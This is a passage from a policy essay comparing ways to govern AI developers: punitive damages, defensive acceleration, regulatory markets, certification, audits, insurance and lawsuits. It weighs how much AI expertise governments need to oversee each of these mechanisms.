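If each small accident did $5 million of harm, the punitive damages would be 19 times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the loss would rarely be constitutional. Juries would also have to estimate how close a small accident came to a catastrophe, which experts disagree about. Weil's idea gets the incentives right, but courts would probably apply a much weaker version of it.

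### Protection that doesn't depend on developers

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed making the world harder to attack, whoever builds the AI. He calls this d/acc, or defensive acceleration. In a 2023 essay he favoured technologies such as secure software, cleaner indoor air to slow epidemics, and tools that help people judge information together. These defences would still work against open-weight models, which no regulator can recall, and they don't require anyone to predict which developer will make a mistake.

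Someone still has to pay for these defences. A bank will buy secure software to protect itself, but clean air in a railway station mostly benefits passengers who pay nothing extra for it, so governments would probably have to fund it. Defences also have to be put in place quickly, because open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only about four to seven months. A hospital that takes a year to replace a vulnerable system would be exposed for at least five months. Defence therefore shifts some of the need for capable staff from the AI regulator to hospitals, water companies and ordinary government departments, which can easily miss an intrusion, as Services Australia did.

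Forethought looks at backstops in case the American government cannot keep up with AI at all. For example, outside groups could build tools in advance for officials to adopt in an emergency, which would help a government that was slow but still functioning. A more severe failure would require bodies that can continue without Washington, and regulatory markets might provide them. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to hold licences from several countries, so a tester licensed in Britain and the EU could keep working if its American licence became meaningless. This would work only if developers valued those other markets and Washington did not forbid them to cooperate.

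### Is a public office always necessary?

Winter and Bullock reply to enthusiasts for private governance that every scheme still needs capacity within government, at least an office to license or supervise the private bodies. Ball, Hadfield and Clark agree, and Winter and Bullock's argument holds for their proposals, but it holds less well for some others.

| Mechanism | Who loses if the check is bad | Does the state need its own AI experts? |
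|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The public, and the tester if it loses its licence | Yes, to judge the testers |
| Opt-in certification | Victims who can no longer sue the developer | Yes, to judge the certifiers |
| Compulsory audit | The public, and the auditor's reputation | Yes, but perhaps only a few |
| Voluntary evaluation | The public, and the evaluator's reputation | No, while companies cooperate |
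| Insurance | The insurer, up to the policy's limit | Not for ordinary losses; yes for setting compulsory cover against catastrophes |
| Lawsuits | The victim, if the court gets it wrong | Mostly no, but courts need expert witnesses |
| Defensive technology | Whoever relied on it | Some, to choose what to fund and protect the state's own systems |

Governments most need their own experts when a private body uses authority delegated by the state and loses little by being wrong. An insurer covering a chatbot's errors has its own money at stake and can learn from hundreds of claims, so the government can leave most of the judgment to it. This does not hold for catastrophes, because the insurer has no past claims to learn from and will not pay for most of the damage.

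Winter and Bullock also argue that a private consortium has no legal power to make a developer follow a standard, even if every other developer accepts it. Insurance and lawsuits can make refusal expensive, but only the state can order a company to stop before anyone has been harmed. Illinois has about a year to find a few people who can tell whether the first audits are any good.
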